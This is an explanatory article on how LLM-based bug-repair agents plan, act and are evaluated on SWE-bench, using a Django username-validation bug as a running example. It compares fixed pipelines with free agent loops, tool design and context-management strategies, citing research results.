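# How LLM agents plan and carry out bug fixes: building, testing and judging repair agents

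## What a repair agent is and why its work is planning

A repair agent is a large language model that fixes a software bug by choosing its own steps. The model is a program trained on huge quantities of text and code to continue whatever text it receives, and on its own it can only produce text. In an agent, other software runs the commands the model writes, so the model can search, read, change and run a project's files and see the results. In *Large Language Model-Based Agents for Software Engineering*, a survey of 106 papers, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) similarly count a system as an agent if it repeatedly acts on its surroundings and takes in the results, which excludes a model that only turns one text into another.

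The agent starts from a written description of a problem and finishes with a proposed change to the code. In between, it decides for itself which files to open, what to try, and when to stop.

### A bug, an issue and a patch

A bug is a mistake in a program that makes it behave in a way its developers did not intend. Developers keep a project's code in a repository, a folder of files with the history of every change to them. Someone who notices a bug usually files an issue, a written report of what goes wrong. The fix is a patch, a list of lines to remove and lines to add. Most projects also have a test suite, a collection of small programs that run parts of the code and check the results. After changing the code, developers rerun the suite to see whether they broke anything else.

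Django, a Python framework for building websites, once had a small bug in its username validation. It checked each new username against the regular expression `^[\w.@+-]+$`, a pattern that describes which strings of characters are acceptable. The `^` marks the start of the name, the square brackets list the permitted characters (letters, digits, the underscore and four punctuation marks), the `+` after them allows one or more, and the `$` marks the end. Robert Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that `$` in Python also matches just before a newline, the invisible character that ends a line of text, if the newline comes last. Django therefore accepted both `joe` and `joe` followed by a newline, which look the same on a screen.

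Grosse proposed replacing `^` and `$` with `\A` and `\Z`, which match only at the true start and end. The contributor who took on the issue ended up with something smaller. The pattern's settings make `^` and `\A` behave identically, so the contributor kept `^` and changed only the end:

```
- regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+ regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The same line appears in two classes, one for usernames in plain English letters and one for usernames in any script, and the patch changes both. Django's current source code still has `\Z` in both places.

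### Repair before agents

Attempts to automate this work are much older than language models. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, trace them to search-based and template-based systems, with papers from 2009 and 2012. A search-based system makes many small variations on the faulty code, runs the test suite on each, and keeps a variant that passes. Template-based repair narrows the search to a stock of common fixes, such as adding a check for a missing value. Both methods rely on tests to guide the repair, so they need a test that the bug causes to fail. For the username bug, these systems would have had no failing test to work from until somebody wrote a test with a newline in it.

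At first, language models changed only how repair programs produced candidate patches. *RepairAgent* (Bouzenia, Devanbu and Pradel, 2024) describes two generations of this approach. In the first, researchers gave the model the buggy code once and took its corrected version. In the second, a fixed program queried the model repeatedly, each time adding the compilation errors or test failures from the previous attempt. The model could use feedback from a failed patch but could not request another file, because the program chose the context in advance, usually the buggy code and sometimes the failing test.

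Repair systems were also usually given the exact faulty lines. RepairAgent, one of the first systems to let the model choose its own next step, was given them by default. It was tested mainly on Defects4J, an older and widely used benchmark of 835 bugs in Java programs.

Most of the difficulty in the username bug was finding the two wrong lines. Anyone who knew which lines they were and had read Grosse's report would only have to type the fix. An agent that starts with the report and the whole repository has to find those lines and decide what would count as a fix.

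### The task as SWE-bench defines it

Most research on repair agents uses a task format that comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) sets out how it works. Each task comes from an issue that developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It returns a patch. The benchmark applies the patch and runs two sets of tests:

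- fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the original code and pass once someone has fixed the bug;
- pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass after it.

The benchmark counts the task as resolved only if every test in both sets passes, and it gives no partial credit. The agent never sees these tests, but it can see and run any tests already in the repository.

A SWE-bench task record also contains the gold patch, which is the fix the developers merged. The documentation for that field includes a warning not to look at the patch if you're trying to solve the problem.

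The username bug is task `django__django-11099`. Debian's copy of Django's *test_validators.py*, from version 4.2.29, has examples of both kinds of test. One checks that the validator raises an error for the name `trailingnewline` followed by a newline. It fails on the old code, which raises no error, and passes on the corrected code. Another checks that Django rejects passwords that are too short. The username fix doesn't affect this, so the test should pass both before and after the fix. If it stopped passing, the patch would have broken something.

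The task belongs to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers vetted in 2024. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on the subset because of faulty tests and contamination, which means that benchmark problems or their solutions have appeared in models' training data. The username task is contaminated. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new pattern and the line numbers of the change when given little more than the task's identifier. The bug is still useful for showing how a repair works, but it is a poor test of skill.

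### Repair as a planning problem

In computer science, planning means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from a current state to a goal. Bouzenia and colleagues describe their agent in these terms. Each prompt contains the current state, the goal, and the available actions. The model picks an action, and the result goes into the next prompt.

The state has two parts. The repository is the contents of the files at that moment, and the history is the issue plus every action the agent has taken and every result it has seen. The agent chooses its next action from the history alone. At the start of a run, the repository holds all of Django, but the history holds only the issue, a few paragraphs by Robert Grosse.

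Actions differ in which part they change. Searching and reading add to the history without changing the repository. An edit changes the repository. Running a test also adds to the history, and it is the only way the agent can find out how the program behaves, rather than what its code looks like. Submitting ends the run.

The agent also has a limited budget. RepairAgent allows 40 rounds by default. *XYEval*, a 2026 study by Wu, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gave agents 150 steps on SWE-bench Verified and 250 on its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. Agents also cost money to run. According to Johnson and Helm's *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026), a single attempt at a task routinely consumes hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Every file the agent opens as a precaution uses up some of its budget.

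The goal is unusual because the agent cannot check whether it has reached it. The final repository scores 1 if all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass on it and 0 otherwise, but the agent does not have these tests.

Classical planning, by comparison, is an older branch of artificial intelligence that works on problems like routing parcels or stacking blocks. A classical planner begins with a complete description of the starting state and a list of actions, each with exact conditions and effects. It can also test whether any state meets the goal. So it can work out the entire plan before acting and verify that the plan will succeed. If no plan exists, a long enough search may prove it.

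None of that carries over to a repair agent. It has not read most of its starting state. It knows precisely how an edit changes the text of a file, but it has to predict how the edit changes the program's behaviour, then check by running something. Some effects will never show up because nothing the agent runs touches them. Planning theory has a framework for acting on incomplete knowledge, the partially observable decision problem, in which a planner takes some actions purely to learn more. A repair agent does something close to this when it reads a file. The fit is imperfect because the planner in the usual version knows what counts as success.

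The missing goal test shapes the work more than the missing knowledge of the code, because an agent can read more files but cannot obtain the hidden tests. It has to write a substitute, which may be a bad one. Xu and Wu give the example of a bug in how a program formats dates for different countries. The agent changes the routine and writes a test that checks that the output is a piece of text. The test passes, but it would have passed on the broken code too. For the username bug, the equivalent would be a script confirming that Django accepts `joe`, which it always did.

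On Defects4J-style bugs, RepairAgent can read the failing test and rerun it after every attempt, so much of the goal is visible. Ordinary software work is usually more like SWE-bench. A bug report seldom comes with a test, and a maintainer's judgement takes the place of SWE-bench's hidden tests.

It is better to treat the issue as one more observation, made by a person who may be mistaken, than as a settled statement of the goal. Grosse's diagnosis was right, but the developers still merged a slightly different fix from the one he proposed. To test what happens when the reporter is wrong, Wu and colleagues used a language model to separate the factual description in each SWE-bench Verified issue from the reporter's suggestions, then replaced the suggestions with a plausible but false one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 77.2% to 68.8%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 90.0% to 75.5%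 on a sample of 200 tasks. The agents still succeeded on most tasks, so they must usually have checked the bad advice against the code or ignored it. But the drop is large for one piece of bad advice, given that the agents had access to the whole repository.

### The loop and the four phases

Since an agent cannot work out its whole plan in advance, it plans one step at a time. It usually works in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing. The model writes a short passage about what to do next and then a command. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, executes the command and adds the output to the text the model reads in the next round. The trajectory of a run is the full record of its reasoning, commands and outputs, in order.

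An observation can be simple. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper on an early and much-copied repair agent, shows one from Django that gives a file's path and its length, 440 lines, followed by the code with numbered lines. The model can use the numbers to specify which lines to change.

Left at that, the loop would have no direction beyond the next step. Scaffolds therefore usually put a plan into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads ahead of everything else. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, find that the common scaffolds all prescribe much the same four phases:

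1. **Navigation.** The agent searches for and reads the files that bear on the issue.
2. **Reproduction.** It writes a test that fails because of the bug, which shows that the bug is real and that the agent has understood it.
3. **Patch.** It edits the program.
4. **Validation.** It reruns the reproduction test, usually with some new ones, to see whether the edit worked.

The agent reproduces the bug and validates its fix to create a substitute for the hidden goal test. A test that fails before the edit and passes after it is the agent's own version of a fail-to-pass test.

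The plan is advice, and the model is free to depart from it at any step, which is often sensible. One successful run in the same paper took nine steps. The agent opened the faulty file, wrote a test that showed the bug and ran it, and edited the code. It then spent three steps building and running a more thorough test, edited the code again to handle some unusual cases, and reran the test before submitting. A plan fixed at the outset would not have included the second edit, because the agent made it in response to something it learned while validating.

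### Two runs on the username bug

Johnson and Helm study how to predict an agent's benchmark score from a handful of its runs. Their paper includes two trajectories on the Django task, with summaries written by a language model. They call the agents System A and System B.

System A first looked for `validators.py` in the folder `contrib/auth`, roughly where Grosse's report places it. The search failed because `contrib/auth` is inside a folder named `django` in the repository. The agent searched again, opened the right file and found both classes with the faulty pattern.

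The agent tried to reproduce the bug with two scripts that used the validators, but both crashed because Django will not run without a settings file and the agent had not provided one. By the time it wrote a third script, which tested the patterns directly, it had already changed lines 10 and 20 of the file, one in each class, to the `\A` and `\Z` version that Grosse suggested. In that script, both patterns rejected a name with a trailing newline. The agent took this as confirmation and submitted the change without running any of Django's own tests or removing its three scripts from the repository. The trajectory for this two-line change is nearly 99,000 characters long.

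System B found the same two classes and made the same two edits. It ran the old and new patterns side by side and saw that the old one accepted a name ending in a newline and the new one rejected it. It also ran the 494 existing tests for Django's authentication code, and all passed. Presumably none of them contained a trailing newline, or someone would have caught the bug earlier, so the passes showed that the change had not broken anything else.

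Johnson and Helm do not report whether the benchmark counted either run as resolved. Since `^` and `\A` are equivalent here, both patches should behave exactly like the developers' own. Before submitting, System B reproduced the bug and then confirmed that it no longer occurred. System A only checked that a correct pattern rejected a bad name, and that check would have passed even if Django had never had the bug.

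## Choosing who decides the next step

System A never ran Django's own tests, and nothing in its software forced it to. A developer could make the tests run every time by writing the order of steps into ordinary code. But the code would follow the same order even when something unexpected happened. System A's first two scripts crashed because Django had no settings file, and the agent recovered because it could read the error and try something else.

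Designers have made this trade-off differently. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, distinguish three levels of freedom for the model. In fixed execution, people write the whole sequence in advance and a program runs it. In scaffolded execution, people define the stages and the permitted moves between them, and the model makes the choices within those limits. In emergent autonomy, the model receives a goal and some tools and works out the sequence itself. Five well-known systems cover this range, and researchers have run all of them with the same models.

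### A fixed pipeline

In Agentless, code decides everything that happens next. The model answers the questions the program puts to it and never picks a tool, so Agentless is not strictly an agent. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, built it to find out whether repair needed agents at all. It has six steps:

1. **Files.** The program sends the model the issue and a tree of the repository's folder and file names, without any code, and requests the files most likely to need a change. A separate search ranks pieces of code by how close their meaning is to the issue's text. The program combines the two lists and keeps three files.
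2. **Classes and functions.** The program sends an outline of those files, with the names of classes and functions but not the code inside the functions. The model picks the parts worth reading.
3. **Lines.** The program sends the full code of those parts, and the model names the places to edit. The program repeats this question four times, because the answers vary.
4. **Patches.** For each of the four answers, the model sees the chosen code with ten lines on either side and writes ten patches, which makes 40 in all.
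5. **Reproduction test.** The model writes 40 versions of a test for the bug. The program runs each on the unfixed code, discards those that do not show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest.
6. **Choice.** The program runs the repository's existing tests on every patch, leaving out any that the model expects a correct fix to change. It keeps the patches that break the fewest tests, then those that pass the reproduction test, and submits the one that occurs most often.

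The early steps suit the username bug. The tree shows that `contrib/auth` is inside the `django` folder, which System A got wrong on its first search. The outline in step 2 includes class values, such as the faulty pattern, so the model would see the bug before opening the file. Step 5 is harder because if a test script crashed for lack of a settings file, Agentless would discard it without showing the model the error. At least one of the 40 scripts would have to get the setup right without that feedback.

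Xia and colleagues had several reasons for not letting the model decide the next step. Models call tools incorrectly, and each bad call costs money. They have many possible actions at every turn and few checks on whether an action makes sense, so they explore without direction. They are also poor at ignoring misleading information, so one wrong step distorts the ones after it. When a run takes 30 or 40 turns, a developer struggles to find where it went wrong.

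In 2024, Agentless's results supported using a fixed sequence of steps. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from the full benchmark, it resolved 32.0% of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o, at an average cost of $0.70 per task. SWE-agent, which lets the model choose every step, resolved 18.3% with the same model at $2.53 per task. No open-source system did better than Agentless, although the best closed commercial one reached 43.0%.

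The weakness of the design is that it cannot return to an earlier step. *PatchPilot* (2025), a paper on a later repair system, points out that Agentless cannot change where it looks for the bug when every patch fails validation. Xia and colleagues found that the selected code still included the code the developers changed on 81.7% of tasks after step 1, 58.3% after step 2 and about half after step 3. A patch in a different place can be correct, but Agentless usually does not recover from a wrong selection at step 2. The closed-source agents also did better than Agentless on issues that gave no clue to the bug's location, which Xia and colleagues attribute to the agents' code search tools.

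### A search stage and a patch stage

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *AutoCodeRover*, split the work into two stages and let the model steer only inside them.

In the search stage, the model can call seven functions that look up a class, a method or a piece of code, either across the repository or within one file or class. A search for a class returns an outline of its methods, since the full text can run to hundreds of lines. The model can request several searches per round. The program runs them, adds the results to the prompt and has the model judge whether it understands the issue well enough. If so, the model names the places to change. Otherwise it searches again, for up to ten rounds in total.

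In the patch stage, a model with a separate prompt receives everything the search found and writes the fix. The program checks that the patch has the right format, applies to the code and contains no syntax errors. It allows three attempts. If tests are available, it can run them too.

One Django task shows why the rounds help. The issue was a request to include the invalid choice in the error message about it. The model first looked up two classes and guessed that one of them, `ModelChoiceField`, had a method called `clean`. It didn't, but the returned outline listed two methods the issue had not mentioned, `to_python` and `validate`. The model read both in the next round, found that `to_python` raised the error, and chose to change that method. Agentless also works from outlines, but it can choose from them only once.

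With GPT-4, AutoCodeRover resolved 19.0% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.43 per task, while SWE-agent resolved 18.0% at $2.51. Each system resolved tasks the other did not, 26 for AutoCodeRover and 23 for SWE-agent. Zhang and colleagues traced most of AutoCodeRover's failures on the 23 tasks only SWE-agent resolved to missing search functions. The model would call a function like `search_file`, which AutoCodeRover did not provide, and then sometimes fail to recover from the error message. A model with an ordinary command line could have searched for the file.

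### Three states and a stated guess

RepairAgent lets the model pick its next tool but restricts which tools are on offer. Bouzenia and colleagues added the restriction because the model in their earlier experiments often got lost in aimless exploration. They defined three states, each with its own tools:

- **Understand the bug.** The agent reads the failing tests and the code around the fault. It leaves this state by writing down a hypothesis, an explicit guess about what is wrong.
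- **Collect information to fix the bug.** The agent searches for code that could go into a fix, such as other places where the program calls the same function.
- **Try to fix the bug.** Each attempt edits the code and runs the test suite, and the software undoes the edit if any test fails. The software also has the model write up to 30 variations on each attempt, in case the fix was nearly right.

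The agent can discard its hypothesis or go back to collect more information at any point. It can declare success only after a fix has passed all the tests.

The software also rebuilds the prompt after every command, whereas most agents add to a growing transcript. The goals and guidelines stay the same. The software updates the current state, the permitted tools, the information gathered so far, the latest result and the number of commands left out of 40. If the model requests exactly the same command twice, the software points out the repetition and does not run it again.

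RepairAgent correctly fixed 164 of the 835 Defects4J bugs with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, including 39 that none of three earlier systems had fixed. In that test, the agent was given the lines to change. On a random sample of 100 bugs, it fixed 21 when given the lines and 16 when an ordinary fault-finding tool supplied the likely locations.

The main evidence for the state machine comes from the same sample. When Bouzenia and colleagues removed it, the agent fixed 14 bugs instead of 21 and the cost rose from $16 to $31. Without the states, the agent often proposed a fix, usually a wrong one, before gathering any information. A difference of seven bugs is modest evidence, and the model is now several generations old.

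The design also depends on a failing test. The username bug came without one, so the agent would have had nothing to look at in the first state.

### A free loop

SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent, from the same developers, run the plain loop of reasoning, acting and observing until the model submits. Their instructions can include the four phases, but their code does not enforce them. SWE-agent gives the model special commands for viewing, searching and editing files. mini-SWE-agent gives it only the ordinary command line, runs each command independently of the previous one, and keeps the whole run as a single list of messages.

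The only decision code still makes in a free loop is when to give up. In their developers' SWE-bench settings, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent both stop a run once it has cost $3. SWE-agent also stops after 150 calls to the model, and mini-SWE-agent after 250 steps. At the limit, SWE-agent submits whatever changes it has made, while mini-SWE-agent submits nothing. This difference affects their scores, especially with a model that rarely finishes by itself.

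### Several agents

Many systems divide a repair among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools. This choice is separate from how much freedom the model has. Martinez and Franch describe multi-agent systems at every point on their scale.

MASAI has five agents that work in a set order. Each decides how to do its own job but can't change what comes next. CodeR has a manager that reads the issue and selects one of four plans, which its designers wrote in advance as diagrams of who does what. HyperAgent puts a planner in charge of three assistants, which find code, edit it and run it. CodeStory Aide assigns an agent to each class or function involved, and the messages these agents exchange determine the order of work.

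An independent developer, Alex Sima, tried 13 ways of organizing a group of agents, each modelled on the structure of a large company. The "Amazon" version was a tree with one manager at the top, and the "Apple" version was a collection of small rival teams. Sima's results suggested that rival teams help because they make a wider range of attempts. If so, part of the benefit comes from making several attempts, which a single agent can also do.

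Dividing the work among several agents gives each model a shorter, more focused prompt. It also adds handovers, and an agent that receives only a summary cannot notice what the summary left out. The evidence does not show that dividing the work raises scores in general.

### What developers submitted

Martinez and Franch examined all 178 entries, from 80 systems, on the SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified leaderboards up to 17 July 2025. They used papers, blog posts and code to work out how each system was organized.

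| Design | Entries on Lite | Entries on Verified | Median score on Verified | Best score on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps, no agent | 23 | 14 | 24.7% | 50.8% |
| Fixed steps, one agent inside a step | 0 | 4 | 53.7% | 68.2% |
| Fixed steps, several agents | 8 | 5 | 63.4% | 75.2% |
| Scaffolded, one agent | 16 | 10 | 56.0% | 70.8% |
| Scaffolded, several agents | 10 | 15 | 40.6% | 74.4% |
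| Free, one agent | 10 | 31 | 54.2% | 73.2% |
| Free, several agents | 2 | 4 | 54.5% | 62.2% |
| Too little information | 10 | 16 | 43.9% | 66.4% |

Pipelines without an agent were the most common design on Lite, the older leaderboard. On Verified, the most common design was a single agent that chooses its own next step, with 31 of the 99 entries. Martinez and Franch suggest that newer models need less elaborate scaffolding around them because they reason better.

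Because each entrant chose its own model, the scores don't show how much the control structure contributes. That would require comparing systems that use the same model. The group without agents includes the benchmark creators' first baselines, which used models such as GPT-3.5 (0.4% on Verified) and Claude 2 (4.4%). These entries lower the group's median regardless of the merits of a fixed pipeline. At the high end, the 75.2% entry combined four models from Anthropic and Google. Statistical tests on the Verified scores found significant differences between the pipelines without agents and three of the groups with agents, but none among the groups with agents. On Lite, the tests found no significant differences.

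### The same models in all five systems

Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, did so while testing whether agents do better with an automatic diagnosis of the failure. Half of their runs had no diagnosis, and those runs allow a direct comparison of the five systems. Each system attempted all 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and again with Qwen3.5 27B, a model anyone can download and run.

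| System | Who chooses the next step | Could run the deciding tests | Resolved with Claude Haiku 4.5 | Resolved with Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeRover | The model, within two stages | Yes | 59.7% | 44.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent | The model | No | 56.0% | 40.3% |
| SWE-agent | The model | No | 53.3% | 23.0% |
| RepairAgent | The model, within three states | Yes | 44.3% | 16.7% |
| Agentless | The code | No | 29.0% | 31.7% |

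AutoCodeRover, with its two stages, does best in the Haiku column, but Smytzek and colleagues warn that the absolute scores of AutoCodeRover and RepairAgent are not comparable with those of the other three systems. AutoCodeRover and RepairAgent could run the benchmark's own fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, and both received a ranking of suspicious methods computed from those tests. AutoCodeRover could also check a patch against the tests and try again if it failed. The other three systems had only the issue and the repository.

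Smytzek and colleagues also used their own versions of AutoCodeRover and RepairAgent. They rewrote AutoCodeRover from its paper because its code has no open licence. They adapted RepairAgent from Java projects to Python ones and did not give it the exact faulty lines, since on SWE-bench that would reveal the fix.

These problems cast doubt on AutoCodeRover's first place, because the tests alone might explain its lead of 11 tasks over mini-SWE-agent. They don't explain RepairAgent's poor result, because it had the deciding tests and still resolved fewer tasks than either free loop. Its limit of 40 commands does not seem to be the cause, since half of its successful fixes with Haiku came by the twelfth command and only 15 of 133 came after the thirtieth. A flaw in the translation might be the cause. Still, the comparison gives no support for restricting a current model to states, though the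 restriction may have helped GPT-3.5.

That leaves mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent and Agentless, which ran on their authors' code without the deciding tests. With Haiku, the two free loops, mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent, resolved far more tasks than the Agentless pipeline. The loops differed from each other by only eight tasks out of 300. When Smytzek and colleagues repeated the Qwen runs, totals for the same system differed by up to seven tasks, so the loops are best treated as equal.

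Some of the pipeline's deficit comes from runs that returned no patch. Agentless returned none on 109 of the 300 tasks with Haiku, but on only 14 with Qwen. This helps explain why it did slightly worse with Haiku, even though Haiku was the stronger model in every other system. Of the patches it returned with Haiku, 46% resolved the task. If the missing patches had succeeded at the same rate, a generous assumption, Agentless would have resolved about 46% of all tasks and still trailed both loops.

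Smytzek and colleagues also left out the meaning-based search in step 1, because it needs a type of model that neither supplier offered them. In the 2024 experiments, removing this search lowered the share of tasks with the right files from 81.7% to 78.7%, a drop too small to explain the gap.

With Qwen, mini-SWE-agent stayed ahead of Agentless, but SWE-agent fell behind it. The spending limit explains much of SWE-agent's fall. SWE-agent seldom ended a run by itself. Of its 300 runs, 223 stopped at the limit, and only 110 produced a patch. Qwen ran on the researchers' own machines, but the software charged its tokens at Haiku's full price, without the discount Haiku receives for text it has already processed. Runs therefore reached the limit after about three million tokens, much sooner than with Haiku. The three systems ranked in the same order in all three repetitions with Qwen, so the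 ranking is not an accident of one run.

The ranking has reversed since 2024. With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 32.0% of these tasks and SWE-agent resolved 18.3%. With Haiku, Agentless resolved 29.0% and SWE-agent resolved 53.3%. Pipelines do improve with better models, and a later version of Agentless reached 40.7% on the Lite leaderboard, but SWE-agent's best entry there reached 56.7%. Xia and colleagues objected to agents mainly because models went off track and could not recover from mistakes. As models get better at staying on track and recovering, a loop lets them make useful further searches, tests and second attempts, while a pipeline only lets them answer the same fixed questions more accurately.

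Neither model in the comparison is close to the best current models, and both ran without extended reasoning. If the trend since 2024 continues, the free loop's lead should grow with stronger models, but this comparison does not test that.

### When a fixed pipeline is still the better choice

The cost argument for a fixed pipeline like Agentless has weakened. In 2024, Agentless cost about a quarter as much per task as SWE-agent. With Haiku, Agentless cost $0.31 per task and mini-SWE-agent cost $0.29, even though mini-SWE-agent processed eight times as many tokens. An agent resends its whole history to the model at every step, and Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for text the model has recently read. Agentless benefits less from that discount and spends more of its budget writing 40 patches and 40 tests.

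The argument still holds for a team that runs its own model without such reuse. With Qwen, Agentless used about 0.5 million tokens for each task it resolved, and mini-SWE-agent used about 5 million. mini-SWE-agent resolved 121 tasks to Agentless's 95, but it used roughly twelve times the computing per task attempted. For a long list of minor bugs, the 26 extra fixes may not be worth that much more computing.

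A pipeline can also work when the project's code won't run. Xia and colleagues found that Agentless resolved 77 of the 300 Lite tasks when it chose among its patches by voting without running any tests, and 96 when it ran tests. An agent in a free loop can read and edit code it cannot run, but it cannot see how the program behaves.

Fixed pipelines are also used in training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training general reasoning models, uses a simplified Agentless that selects whole files and then writes the patch directly. The model improves through reinforcement learning, and because only patch writing is rewarded, training can concentrate on the quality of the patch. When an agent chooses its own steps, one reward covers dozens of searches, edits and test runs, and it is hard to tell which of them led to it.

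A team that mainly wants certain steps to happen every time can require those steps without fixing the whole sequence. PatchPilot keeps a fixed order of stages but sends partly correct patches back for another attempt, with their test results, and it reached 64.6% on SWE-bench Verified. A developer can also let the model choose its own steps but have the surrounding code run the existing tests before accepting a submission. That rule would have prevented System A from submitting an untested fix while still letting it recover from its two crashed scripts.

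## Equipping the agent with tools and memory

Even in a free loop, where the model picks every step, the developer has to decide in advance which commands the model can use and how much of the run so far to include in its prompt before each step. The second decision matters because the model has no memory of anything the scaffold leaves out of the prompt.

### Commands built for a model

The developers of SWE-agent argued in 2024 that a language model needs its own way of operating a computer, much as a programmer benefits from a good code editor. They called this an agent-computer interface: the commands available to the model, plus the form in which results come back. *SWE-agent* describes these parts:

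- **Search.** Special commands look for file names or for text inside files. A search with more than 50 matches returns none of them and asks for a narrower query.
- **Viewing.** A viewer shows 100 lines of a file at a time, with line numbers.
- **Editing.** One command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. A linter, which checks code for errors without running it, inspects the new version first. If the edit breaks the syntax, the scaffold discards it and reports the error.
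- **History.** The scaffold collapses all but the last five results to one line each.

Editing is hard in an ordinary shell, the command line that programmers use to run programs. The model must either rewrite the whole file or use a find-and-replace utility such as `sed`. To fix the username bug this way, the model has to escape the backslash in `\Z`, because backslashes have a special meaning in `sed`. If it loses the backslash, the new pattern requires a capital Z and Django rejects almost every username, but `sed` prints no warning. With SWE-agent's edit command, the model replaces lines 10 and 20 and sees the new text each time.

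SWE-agent resolved 18.0% of SWE-bench Lite tasks with GPT-4 Turbo. The same model resolved 11.0% with only a shell, and 7.3% if its prompt also lacked a worked example. Removing SWE-agent's edit command lowered its rate to 10.3%, and removing the linter lowered it to 15.0%.

A badly designed command can be worse than none. When the search tool showed its matches one at a time, the model stepped through all of them, sometimes until its budget ran out. The agent resolved 12.0% of tasks with this tool and 15.7% with no search commands. The smaller differences amount to seven or nine tasks out of 300, so they may be partly due to chance.

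### Only a shell

mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a shell, is about 100 lines of code long and has scored above 74% on SWE-bench Verified. That score came from much newer models, so it does not show whether special commands would still have helped them.

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) varied the tools in two commercial agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent attempted 100 SWE-bench tasks with its normal tools, with a shell and read-only file tools, and with a single tool that runs code. Success rates differed by less than three percentage points between these setups. The single tool cut costs by 19.9% on Codex, where the model packed about 2.5 operations into each step. It raised costs by 14.4% on Claude Code, though that difference could be chance. Most of the extra cost came from runs on tasks the agent failed.

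Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code and ran Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model passed 36 and 37 tasks in two runs, compared with 35 or 36 with all its tools. With the editing tools but no shell, it couldn't run tests, but it still passed 34.

Claude Opus 5 is a strong model, however, and a developer working with a small open one cannot assume the same result.

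### Why a long run outgrows the model

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called its context window, is measured in tokens. In a simple scaffold, the transcript grows with every step, and when it no longer fits, the run ends, even if the agent is halfway through an edit.

Most of this text is tool output. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found in *The Complexity Trap* that tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn. One command can return a whole source file or the log of a long test suite. At around four characters per token, even System A's run on the username bug comes to about 25,000 tokens, most of a 32,000-token window.

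Some current models have context windows of a million tokens, but a long transcript still costs money at every step. Models also make poorer use of information in the middle of a long text.

There are three main remedies:

- **Drop old output.** The scaffold replaces old tool results with a short placeholder but keeps all of the model's reasoning and commands. If it keeps the last 10 results, then at turn 30 the model sees the output of turns 20 to 29 in full and placeholders for turns 1 to 19. The transcript still grows, only more slowly.
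- **Store it for recall.** The scaffold saves the old output outside the transcript and gives the model a tool to fetch it back.
- **Summarize.** A separate call to a model condenses the oldest turns into a few paragraphs. Later summaries absorb earlier ones, so the transcript stops growing without limit. Each summary costs an extra call and may omit something the agent will need.

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared two of these remedies, dropping old output and summarizing, in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, an open model, the agent resolved 53.4% of tasks at $1.29 per task when it used neither method. Dropping old output gave 54.8% at $0.61, and summarizing gave 53.8% at $0.64. Costs roughly halved in four of the five model setups. The success rate barely changed in most setups, but Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on fell from 40.4% to 36.4% with dropping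 and 31.4% with summarizing. A hybrid of the two methods cost 7% less than dropping alone and 11% less than summarizing alone.

### Two thresholds

A scaffold can combine all three remedies by trying the cheap one first. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, set a soft threshold at 60% of the usable window and a hard threshold at 85%. In a usable window of 100,000 tokens, these would fall at 60,000 and 85,000. After every turn, the scaffold works through these steps:

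1. It adds the latest reasoning, command and output to the history. If the model has asked for a stored result, the scaffold puts that back too.
2. It sets aside the opening instructions, the task description and the most recent turns, which always stay word for word. The recent part may fill up to 30% of the window and includes at least two turns.
3. If the history has reached the soft threshold, the scaffold saves each bulky tool output from the middle section to a file. In its place it leaves a stub that gives the length of the output and a number for recalling it.
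4. If the history is still above the hard threshold, the scaffold has the model summarize the oldest turns under fixed headings, which include the goal, the files touched, errors met and the next step.

In a run that never reaches 60%, the model sees everything.

### Testing one part at a time

Fan and colleagues built this procedure into their own scaffold so they could change one part and keep the rest fixed. The basic loop, the 300-step limit and the safety checks were always the same. They ran four open models: three sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Mistral Medium 3.5, with 128 billion.

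Fan and colleagues tested four models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which are done entirely on a command line. They tried five ways of handling the history at four window sizes, plus one setting without a planning tool and one with only a shell. Across the four models and two benchmarks, these 22 settings make 176 combinations, each run once.

The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved with no management of the history and with the two-threshold procedure.

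| Window | History | Nemotron-3 30B | Nemotron-3 120B | Nemotron-3 550B | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | Unmanaged | 9.4% | 11.4% | 6.4% | 12.6% |
| 32,000 tokens | Two thresholds | 21.2% | 42.2% | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| 64,000 tokens | Unmanaged | 20.8% | 34.0% | 29.4% | 52.8% |
| 64,000 tokens | Two thresholds | 25.8% | 41.8% | 63.4% | 66.0% |
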